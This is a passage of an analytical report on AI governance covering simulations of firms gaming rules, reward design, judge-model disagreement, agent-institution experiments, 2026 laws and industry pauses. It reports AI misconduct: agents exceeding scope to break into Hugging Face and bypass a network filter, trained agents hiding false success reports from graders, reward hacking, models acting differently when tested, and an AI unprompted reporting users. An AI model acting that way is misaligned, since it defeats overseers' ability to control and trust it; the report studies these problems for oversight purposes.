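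These results support policies that make checks easier, such as standard documents and published audits. However, the model represents the regulator only as a fixed penalty, which assumes that somebody is willing to impose it. Users can also check only what they can see. A customer can notice that an AI model invents legal cases, but not that it could help a stranger make a weapon.

### Firms that learn where the limit is

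In all these models, developers simply choose between safe and unsafe conduct. When a rule sets a numerical limit, a company can instead stay just inside it. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), Xufeng He simulates this for rules written so that computers can apply them. Such rules are clearer and easier to test against, but this also makes it easier for a company to find out exactly how much it can get away with.

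The simulation has 80 firms, which choose among seven strategies that range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Riskier conduct costs less and causes more harm. Firms learn by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of how well each strategy pays, and by copying profitable competitors. The simulation runs 30 times for each of five kinds of regulation, with different random events each time. Each run lasts 240 periods, and the results come from the last 30 per cent.

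He separates what firms do from what the regulator sees, which is the study's main methodological contribution. When measurement becomes more precise, firms can appear to move toward the limit even though they were already there. The table therefore gives both the share of firms whose conduct was actually just inside the limit and the share whose conduct appeared to be. The harm and rule-change figures are scores on the simulation's own scales.

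| Regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Firms that appeared to be | Harm to consumers | Amount of rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague fixed rules | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Machine-readable fixed rules | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Machine-readable rules with ordinary updates | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Machine-readable rules with a regulator that learns | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
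| Machine-readable rules with random audit margins and an outcome check | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

Making the fixed rules machine-readable moved more firms close to the limit and raised harm by about 15 per cent. The regulator's measurements changed more than the firms' conduct did, so a regulator that relied on them would have greatly overestimated the change.

With ordinary updates, the regulator adjusts the limit and the number of audits when it sees more harm or more firms near the limit. These updates reduced harm slightly but had no reliable effect on how many firms stayed close to the limit. Many firms found the new limit and settled just inside it.

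The design in the last row reduced harm to 0.177 without changing the expected number of audits. It randomly varies the margin inspectors use to decide whom to audit, so a firm just inside the limit can't be sure of avoiding attention. It also includes an outcome check, which lets the regulator step in when a firm appears to cause harm, even if the firm has obeyed the rule. The regulator's information about harm is imprecise and partly delayed.

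The outcome check accounted for most of the reduction in harm. In a smaller set of 12 runs, removing it raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random margins raised it only to 0.179. Increasing audits by a third without either feature left harm at 0.196. Random audits may be more valuable in practice than these results suggest, because in Burnat and Davidson's simulation they defeat false reporting, whereas He uses randomness mainly to discourage firms from staying near the limit.

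A regulator that learned by trial and error when to tighten or relax its rules also did fairly well, with harm of 0.183. But it changed its rules nearly 13 times as much as one that made ordinary updates. A developer planning a year-long training run would find such rules very hard to follow. He notes that the regulator may have had too little training and that its goals did not fully reflect the value of stable rules. The result therefore doesn't rule out a better version.

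### How much the simulation can tell us

The best machine-readable design did no better on harm than vague fixed rules, which scored 0.175. This suggests that a government making its rules more precise should add an outcome check at the same time. The result does not show that vague rules are better, because the simulation measures little of what makes clear rules useful, such as fairness between firms and a developer's ability to plan.

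Some of the result follows from the simulation's assumptions that machine-readable rules make measurements more precise but also let firms adjust faster and copy each other more readily. When only the measurements became more precise, the share of firms just inside the limit was 0.376, compared with 0.413 when all the changes were included. Whether clearer rules really make firms adjust faster and copy each other more is an empirical question. He says that the numbers do not come from a real industry and that the statistical tests describe differences between simulated runs.

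The findings also depend on how "just inside" is defined. If the band below the limit is almost twice as wide, most of the difference between vague and machine-readable rules disappears, and so does the last design's effect on the number of firms near the limit. The difference between vague and machine-readable rules remained when penalties were higher, so weak penalties don't explain it.

Having only a handful of leading AI developers makes oversight harder in some ways and easier in others. In an industry of 80 firms, a profitable workaround can spread by imitation, and the regulator can learn from averages. With only seven, one developer's choice can determine most of the harm, and a developer may be important enough to negotiate with the regulator or threaten to leave. But inspectors can examine all seven. If each releases two models a year, inspectors could audit all 14 releases and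 use random visits to check what happens between releases, such as how developers use unreleased models internally.

Outcome checks will probably be weaker for these developers than in the simulation, where harm is frequent enough for a regulator to notice. If a dangerous model has a 2 per cent chance each month of causing a visible incident, there is a 78 per cent chance that it will cause none in a year, and the first incident could be a catastrophe. A regulator of the seven developers would therefore need to look for earlier signs, such as failed attacks, safeguards that outsiders bypassed after release, or cases where a model exceeded its permissions without doing damage.

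These signs can also become targets. If every reported near miss leads to a penalty, developers will have reason to report fewer of them. He recommends that an outcome check normally lead to a review or closer inspection, with automatic liability only where the law expressly provides for it. Inspectors should choose whom to examine at random, without secretly changing what the law requires. Companies should receive reasons for a decision and be able to challenge it. For the seven developers, inspectors could look for some near misses themselves and compare them with the reports. Concealing an incident would then be riskier for a developer than disclosing it.

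## What changes when the AI systems under the rules are trained?

A company responds to a penalty because its staff decide to change what they do, whereas an AI system changes mainly when its developer trains it. A developer can therefore apply a rule by limiting what a system may do while it runs, or by using the rule in training to shape what it tends to do.

Suppose developer D is testing an agent, and a rule forbids the agent to contact computers outside the test network. D can run a separate program between the agent and the internet to block every outside connection. If the program works, the agent can't make these connections, whatever its tendencies. D can also penalise attempted connections in training until the agent stops trying. The agent will probably still avoid outside connections where no program blocks them, but it might attempt them in a situation that training didn't cover.

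Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, regards the two methods as complements. The paper is about agents that control heating, energy and transport. Ghoroghi proposes an independent program that checks each command against a physical model of the building and blocks forbidden ones. Because the model can be wrong, Ghoroghi also calls for audits of the program and a way for people to appeal.

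Blocking works best for acts that a program can easily recognise, such as opening an outside connection. Recognising that a message would mislead a customer takes interpretation. Training can cover such cases, though less reliably.

Using both methods helps most when they fail independently. If an agent attempts a forbidden connection in one task in 1,000 and the block misses one attempt in 100, a breach occurs once in 100,000 tasks. But if the agent has learned to try only where the block is weak, breaches could be almost as common as attempts.

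### How a reward replaces a rule

Anthropic's Constitutional AI is a method for training a model on written principles, and it shows how a rule can be turned into a reward. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A model answers harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the model rewrites the answer. The developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model then writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one in each pair that better follows a principle. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to move the new model towards the kind of answer the judge picks.

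In this last step, the principle affects the model only through the judge's choices, so an answer that doesn't follow the principle but looks compliant to the judge earns the same reward as one that does.

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, argues that every reward is a stand-in for what people want, because nobody can assign a value to every action in every situation. In one example, researchers rewarded a simulated robot hand when a human evaluator thought it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Nay also cites research in which more capable agents often earned higher rewards while doing worse at what their designers wanted, so more capable models won't necessarily solve the problem.

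Penalties can hide false reporting. Suppose developer E trains an agent on 1,000 programming tasks and rewards it whenever it reports that its software works. The agent fails at 300 tasks but reports success on all of them, because an honest report of failure earns nothing. Of these 300 false reports, 150 are of a kind that an automated grader can sometimes detect, and it catches 30 of them. It can't detect any of the other 150.

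E now adds a large penalty for each false report the grader catches. The agent learns to report honestly in the 150 cases where the grader might catch it, and continues to report falsely in the rest. The number caught falls from 30 to zero, so the problem seems to be solved, but half of the false reports remain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen during training without anyone at E intending it.

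Suppose an outside evaluator has a different check that E has never used in training and that catches one in five false reports of either kind. The evaluator would find 60 false reports before the penalty and 30 afterwards, and would correctly conclude that half the false reports remain. If E started training on this check too, the check would become less informative in the same way.

### Which signals to keep out of training

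The rules therefore have to settle which compliance signals developers may use in training and which they must reserve for independent checking. Training on a reserved signal could make the model better, but it is still worth reserving at least some signals, because otherwise nobody can tell whether training improved the model's conduct or only its scores.

OpenAI, for example, stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and someone who reads those steps may notice a plan to break a rule. If graders penalised such plans, the model might learn to omit them from its reasoning but still carry them out. Keeping the reasoning from the graders therefore makes it more useful as evidence of what the model plans to do.

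OpenAI's practice is only a partial safeguard. Rewards for final answers may still change the reasoning that leads to them, and the practice does not bind OpenAI's rivals. A common rule could require all seven developers to record what each grader received, so an auditor could check.

A developer can also make a check less reliable without training on it directly. If E builds ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on the evaluator's check, it is selecting for that score, though more slowly than training would. The seven developers could limit how often each may submit a model before release, and let evaluators replace some of the tests each time. When a check reveals a fault, the developer should look for the cause in the model's training and then submit the model to a new check, instead of adjusting it until it passes the old one.

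An incident in July 2026 shows why evaluators also need to protect the scoring. OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond their permitted scope and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After a brief independent investigation, published in August, METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers.

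The limits on what the agents could do had failed, so their tendencies mattered. METR thought the agents tended to pursue the signal, as one would expect of agents that had learned to pursue scores. But this is a judgment about motives in a single incident, and it doesn't establish that rewards in training caused the tendency.

### Do models interpret a rule in the same way?

Even an honest judge model has to interpret the rule. He et al. describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, GPT-4 decided to lock a couple in the lift for their own safety.

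To measure how much interpretations differ, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The measure of disagreement was entropy,

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of models that gave a particular answer. With yes-or-no answers and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

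For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one of which required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 per cent. These figures sound worse than they are, because one dissenting model is enough for a conversation to count. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13 per cent of the time, half of the conversations would lack unanimity. But to reach 85 per cent, each would have to depart from it about 32 per cent of the time, which is a lot for a rule that is supposed to guide training.

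The researchers then told the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules in 5,000 conversations. They used 12 methods adapted from judges, such as keeping closely to the wording or following the rule's broader purpose. For all five rules, disagreement was highest or close to it when the models had no such instructions. Many of the methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

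Rewording the rules helped more, at least by this measure. In a separate experiment, one model applied each of the 12 methods to five rules, as if it were 12 interpreters. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut average entropy from 0.413 to 0.033.

But rewording a rule can also weaken it. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revised version only forbade promoting or condoning them. A response that doesn't mention torture complies with the new rule but arguably not with the old one. Surprisingly, most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues accept that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its makers intended.

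These disagreements matter because a judge model's interpretation becomes the reward. If A and B adopt the same written rule but use different judges, they may train their models to behave differently, and both can sincerely claim to comply. As He and colleagues point out, courts have precedents, appeals and records of what legislators meant, while Constitutional AI has no comparable safeguards. The seven developers could attach a set of decided cases to each rule and require every judge model to reproduce the decisions. Some cases would need to stay secret, or developers could train their judges to pass without improving their judgment elsewhere.

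### Are general standards cheaper for AI systems?

For people, as Kaplow argued, specific rules usually cost more to write and general standards cost more to apply. Nay claims that "for AI, this is flipped". Training a model to follow a standard such as "act in the client's best interests" is expensive, but the model can then apply it to new situations cheaply. Nay also expects models to learn what a standard means from past court decisions, without a new ruling each time.

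Nay tested this on questions drawn from US court opinions about fiduciary duty, the obligation of advisers and directors to serve the people who rely on them. OpenAI's latest model at the time answered 78 per cent correctly, compared with 27 per cent for one from 2020. Models have improved a lot since, so the trend is more informative than either figure. Specific rules can also be hard for computers to apply. In an experiment Nay describes, 52 programmers separately wrote software to enforce simple speed limits, and their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations from the same data.

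The newer evidence supports only part of the claim. Five models can judge thousands of conversations at very little cost, but they often disagree, and if the rule has a correct interpretation, some of those judgments must be wrong. In the earlier example, an evaluator applying a standard cost an average of 1.5 per use, including mistakes that cost 10 each. Suppose a model costs 0.01 per use but is wrong one time in five. If its mistakes also cost 10 each, its average cost is 2.01 per use, which is more than the evaluator's 1.5.

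He and colleagues did not test fiduciary duty, though, and their models had no centuries of case law to draw on about what shows a desire for humanity's benefit. Nay may still be right about standards that courts have applied many times. The seven developers would do better to borrow such a standard than to invent one and assume that their models will interpret it the same way.

### Experiments with institutions of AI agents

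When many agents work together, rules also govern how they make joint decisions. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a small state with 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. The agents had detailed life stories, fears and hidden aims. Over ten sessions, they had to deal with a 40 per cent budget shortfall and a water shortage.

The researchers varied the constitution and the form of debate. A minimal charter had few rules, weakly enforced. A fuller charter put principles such as minority participation and public welfare into the instructions for legislators and the prime minister. Debate was either free or led by an AI mediator. The researchers measured power-seeking with an index that counted statements such as proposals to exclude the opposition, weighted by severity. The table gives averages for three arrangements, all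 with the same electoral system.

| Arrangement | Power-seeking index | Change in citizens' welfare | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | −0.21 | 2 |
| Fuller charter, free debate | 0.92 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Fuller charter, mediated debate | 0.45 | 0.18 | 9 |

The drop in the index is large, but the index measures language. Agents told to include minorities will probably propose excluding them less often, whether or not they stop seeking power. The charter may therefore have improved the index more than the agents' conduct, although the change in welfare gives some reason to think it improved both. Srinivasan and Patapati ran few simulations of each arrangement. They also report no results for a mediator with the minimal charter, so we can't tell how much the mediator would achieve alone.

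*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an experiment that would separate the effects of instructions from those of enforceable limits. So far the paper has only predictions, not results. In each run, 200 agents, 15 per cent of them adversarial, would share limited resources and complete joint projects over 200 rounds. One arrangement has no governance, and another puts rules in the agents' instructions. A third turns rules that the agents vote on into smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. The full system adds financial incentives and a simulated human judge.

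Ruan and Zhang predict that agents will comply more when contracts enforce the rules than when instructions merely state them. They also predict that the full system will complete at least eight of ten projects, while the ungoverned agents complete fewer than four. They state in advance which results would count against their predictions, which will make the findings more credible. But with ten runs of each arrangement, the experiment can reliably detect only very large differences. The full system also adds several features at once, so a success would not show which feature caused it.

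Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, examine whether the threat of members leaving a group deters its leader from exploiting them. In their model, members share a fixed cost of 1 per round, but a member who gives up control to a leader loses 0.6, so joining is worthwhile only in a group of at least three. A leader can exploit a member and gain 0.4 per round for five rounds, after which the member leaves and the others share the cost among fewer people.

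In a group of seven, with later rounds counting slightly less, the leader gains 1.96 in total by exploiting one member but loses 2.26 if that member is lost, so exploitation isn't worthwhile. In a group of eight, losing one member adds less to the leader's share of the burden, so the loss falls to 1.70 and exploitation becomes worthwhile. A larger group is less of a burden to run, but its leader has less reason to treat any one member well.

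The researchers then ran five pairs of simulations, each with 30 agents powered by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In each pair, one simulation began with a single leader in charge of everyone and the other with all the agents independent. Both then followed the same rules, so the comparison is between starting distributions of power.

| | One leader at the start | Independent agents at the start |
|---|---|---|
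| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven agents | 55% | 62% |
| Exploitation of members after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Members' share of the gains from forming groups | −4.4% | 8.1% |

When power was concentrated at the start, more exploitation followed, and members as a whole ended up slightly worse off than if they had stayed alone. Competition between groups did not protect members well in either case. One reason is that departures are permanent in the model, while in the simulation agents who had left could rejoin and leaders could recruit replacements. The threat of leaving is much weaker when a leader can expect to replace those who go.

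Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, 1,988 of the decisions that Luna's leaders had faced. Sol chose to exploit additional members in 42 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit them, Luna's explanations mostly mentioned the future harm from losing members, while Sol's mostly mentioned that others would replace them. Sol never led a society, the explanations may not reveal what caused the choices, and five pairs of runs are too few for firm conclusions. Still, if one model exploits a weakness in a rule more often than another, a rule that worked with earlier agents needs to be tested again with newer ones.

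### Who should have the duty?

Ruan and Zhang propose linking every agent to a human owner, who can lose a deposit when the agent breaks a rule. This has a clear advantage over punishing the agent, because a developer or owner has money and legal standing, while a fine can change an agent's conduct only if somebody turns it into a lower reward in training. Making developers responsible for results also leaves them free to choose the best combination of blocks and training.

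Holding owners responsible for results leaves gaps, however. Ruan and Zhang concede that an owner willing to bear the loss can keep a harmful agent running until someone detects it. Ghoroghi notes that individually safe agents can together cause harm that none of them chose, which makes it hard to decide whose owner should pay. Courts also act long after the fact, when an agent may already have acted thousands of times.

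Others therefore want the law to guide AI systems directly. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, contrasts law as an umpire, which penalises bad conduct, with law as a coach, which gives AI systems statutes and court decisions to learn from. An agent asked to book you a hotel room would learn from the law of agency to put your interests ahead of the developer's commission. It would learn from criminal law not to blackmail the hotelier for a discount, even if you wouldn't mind. Boeglin builds on work such as *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and others, about designing agents to obey human laws.

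A duty placed on an AI agent can prevent harm that a penalty for its developer would only punish afterwards. But the duty has no effect until someone trains the agent to follow it or limits what the agent may do, so the problems of rewards and interpretation return. An agent may also go too far in applying a duty. He and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried, without explicit instructions to do so, to report users to the authorities for conduct it judged extremely immoral. They suggest that vague principles could lead to such behaviour, but admit that the cause is hard to establish.

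The stronger objection is that developers might use an agent's duties as an excuse, arguing that the agent broke the law and they did not. The seven developers can avoid this by treating an agent's duties as requirements on whoever builds it. Each would have to train its agents to refuse a short list of clearly defined acts, such as entering another organisation's computers without permission, and would remain liable if an agent committed one. Broad duties, such as serving humanity, are poor candidates for the list because models interpret them so differently.

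Customers complicate this because, after buying an agent, they often decide what it may do. Suppose a customer removes the program that blocks D's agent from contacting outside computers, and the agent then breaks into one. The customer should be responsible for removing the block, and D should be responsible for selling an agent that tended to break into computers when nothing stopped it. To divide the blame fairly, a court would need to know how the agent behaved before the sale, preferably from tests that D had not used to train it.

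## How were the rules in force in 2026 chosen?

By the end of 2026, lawmakers in the European Union and several US states had adopted rules for developers of the most capable models, and the US government had signed a voluntary accord with six companies. The table compares four of these measures. Of the four, only the European duties were legally binding on developers in 2026, because the New York and California laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

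| | EU duties for general-purpose models | New York's RAISE Act | California's SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | European Parliament and most national governments | Two chambers and the governor | Two chambers and the governor | The president and six companies |
| Time taken | 52 months from proposal to duties, 64 to enforcement | 9 months to signature | 18 months to signature | Signed at one meeting, with first deadlines three months later |
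| How specific | General duties, with detail in an optional code | Published safety plans and 72-hour incident reports | Requirements for auditors, with no state safety standards | One page, with no tests |
| How to revise it | New law, or a simpler procedure for the computing threshold | New state law | New state law | Agreement among the signatories |
| Who checks | European Commission | An office in the state's financial regulator | Private verifiers, if a developer hires one | An auditor that each company hires |
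| Cost of a breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No penalty for declining an audit | No legal penalty |

### The European Union

The European Parliament and the national governments both had to approve the AI Act. The governments vote by qualified majority, which requires 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. No single country could therefore block the Act to win a concession. Developers could lobby but had no vote.

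Lawmakers left the detail to the voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still had to meet the Act's general duties. Because the code was voluntary, no developer could veto its details for the companies that did sign, but the Commission has to judge several methods of compliance.

Postponing parts of the Act was easier than passing it. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. The package moves the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of those duties would otherwise have started on 2 August, six days after the package took effect. Anyone who wanted a better package had to settle quickly or let companies face duties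 for which they still lacked technical standards. The package did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

### Three American states

The first version of California's SB 813 resembled a proposal by the policy researcher Dean Ball for state-licensed private bodies to oversee developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the state's attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence against some lawsuits. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), names as the bill's source.

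An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a later version of the bill, under which a state commission would have written procedures for suspending auditors and two sets of standards: a minimum based on existing law and a more demanding one based on best practice. On 24 August 2026, legislators removed the commission and the standards, and made clear that no developer has to hire a verifier. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed these changes in a letter, arguing that companies' own risk assessments avoid the problems of outside audits. The bill became law 16 days later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

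FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) records that the Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill in January by 31 votes to 7, with only 21 needed. That majority didn't protect the bill's content, because the Assembly and the governor also had to agree. The letter shows what some companies wanted, but not that their lobbying caused the cuts.

The remaining scheme is voluntary, so California will have rules for AI auditors but won't require developers to use one. Senator McNerney's office says that independent verification organisations will assess AI models under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency and will have to show appropriate expertise. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes California's new laws, which include AB 1405, as creating a process for validating AI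 auditors.

Illinois has taken the opposite approach with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The delay gives auditors time to hire and train staff, and developers could look for qualified auditors among those California has validated. But the first audits will cover models far more capable than any the legislators had seen.

In New York, the governor could refuse to sign a bill until legislators changed it. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

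Larger fines can deter more profitable breaches. Suppose developer A has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so its largest possible European fine is €600 million. If inspectors detect one breach in four, that fine would deter a breach that gains A less than €150 million. At the same detection rate, New York's fine for a first violation would deter only a breach that gains A less than $250,000. Bad publicity or lost customers may worry A more than a fine of that size.

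The federal government can also weaken state laws. Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Presidential Executive Order on a national artificial intelligence policy framework* (2025) describes a December 2025 order that makes states' eligibility for some broadband funding depend on their AI laws. The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to start work on a federal reporting standard for AI models. Developers therefore can't assume that a state law will last just because it is hard to repeal within the state.

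### The White House accord

In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials would examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring. The largest developers met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the rules. This secrecy favours large companies, because a developer such as G can't prepare for rules it can't read, while A has heard about them from officials.

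On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which has four layers: controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision. The accord also names no auditors and does not specify what they must test. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and replace one it finds too strict.

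The government and the six companies added some deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. So an auditor could start a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. The companies will also "aim" for their board committees to meet by 31 January.

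Crowell & Moring compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023. The accord's signatories say only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and independent evaluation.

### Whose consent counted

The companies had to consent to the accord, but not to the AI Act or the state laws. This probably explains the difference in penalties better than the number of parties does. Six companies can agree quickly on duties that each will interpret for itself, and none has much reason to agree to fines. Companies can try to persuade legislators, which may be enough to remove most of a bill, as in California, but they cannot block it by refusing to sign.

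The cases fit the earlier model of approval thresholds only loosely. The EU needed the most consent and took the longest, but it was also writing a much longer law. New York and California have the same formal procedure, but New York took half as long to adopt a stricter law. Interest groups, governors and the content of a bill evidently matter too. The comparison leaves out proposals that failed, such as California's SB 1047, a bill on safety duties and liability that the governor vetoed in 2024.

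It is too early to say whether any of these rules reduces harm. In October 2026 the Commission was still reviewing developers' answers to its first questions, and the accord's auditors had not started work. New York's fines and California's verifiers are also untested. If incidents fall in 2027, it will be hard to attribute the drop to any one rule, because the largest developers are subject to several and are also changing their own practices.

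### What developers did themselves

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each developer, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic committed to the first step by promising evaluators permanent access like that of employees, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Demis Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details still needed work.

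OpenAI could match the first step at once because it needed nobody's permission and didn't have to slow down. The second step is much harder because developers that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

On 14 September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models and invited public comments for six weeks. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its scope without permission, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. Microsoft decides whether to change these rules in response to the comments.

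Developers have also paused some of their own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside cybersecurity evaluations and a several-week pause in its riskier training environments. In September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links this to an agent that got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

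These pauses show that a developer can stop costly work at short notice. They are weaker evidence that it would slow down because of a danger it shares with its rivals. Each pause followed problems with the developer's own models, which threatened its reputation and legal position as well as the public. The developer also decided for itself when the work was safe to resume.

One company's disclosure can prompt others to look for similar faults. After OpenAI reported the July attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found the first three of the four break-ins it has reported. This is a reason to require developers to share incident reports, which helps all of them even if they don't agree on a pace.

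### What competition law lets rivals agree

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm to competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that a court could treat an agreed pause as a limit on output, in which case it would not consider the safety benefits.

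Safety is not a reliable defence under the rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. Developers would have to show that their agreement helped competition, for example by letting them offer a product that customers would otherwise not trust.

Felstead examines four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In the scheme, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards.

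| Version | Why other developers pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between developers | They have promised each other | High, with a risk of the per se rule |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised the same auditor | Considerable, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | The law compels them | None, since obeying the requirement does not violate antitrust law |

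The law therefore restricts the weakest and strongest kinds of coordination less than those in between. The weakest, a voluntary pause, is lawful but may collapse when one rival continues. A compulsory pause, the strongest kind, solves that problem, but a legislature or regulator has to impose it.

The argument for a shared auditor relies on cases in which competitors need common rules to offer a product at all. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college sports because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on the size of the field or the number of players. AI developers can sell models without a common safety test, so these cases support them less than they support a sports league.

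US officials have given developers little help with this uncertainty. In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Anthropic asked regulators that year to explain which kinds of safety coordination are allowed. A statute does guarantee that courts will judge organisations that develop standards under the rule of reason, which may help the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. The EU exempts some joint research, but competitors qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is at most 25 per cent, and the exemption generally does not cover agreements to limit output.

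Testing and sharing safety findings are easier to defend legally than pauses. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Developers share some safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The legal risk rises if they exchange prices or release plans, or agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even if they want the money for research. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that a government or private oversight body could reduce this risk by passing safety information between rivals.

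Political support for coordination does not prevent lawsuits over it. The signatories of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord does not legally require them to do anything. Felstead notes that private companies and individuals can sue under antitrust law and bring most of the cases. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

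The seven developers' founding agreement would face the same problem. If five of them vote to delay every release until it passes a new test, a customer could call the delay a limit on output. The developers' legal position would be stronger if they proposed the test and a regulator with legal authority decided whether to require it. That would also give the public a say, since the regulator could refuse a test designed to exclude F and G.

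### Who should do the checking?

A state agency, a licensed private body or a developer's own staff could check whether the developer complies with the rules. All three can be captured, meaning they come to serve the interests of those they oversee.

| Checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | How capture could occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Taxpayers, or developers through a compulsory levy | The government or legislature | Officials rely on developers for information and may want jobs with them |
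| Licensed private body | Developers, through fees | A developer by switching to another body, or the state by revoking the licence | Bodies compete for clients by being lenient |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer, unless a contract says otherwise | The developer, unless a contract says otherwise | Evaluators depend on the developer for their pay and access |

A state agency has the clearest authority to compel a developer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six oversight arrangements and rates accountability as strong at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers submit evidence before a device reaches the market, advisory committees discuss that evidence in public, and the FDA can withdraw a device's authorisation. But Rost made all the ratings alone, and most of these devices are simple enough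 for reviewers to assess. Some recent general-purpose models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes them much harder for an agency to assess.

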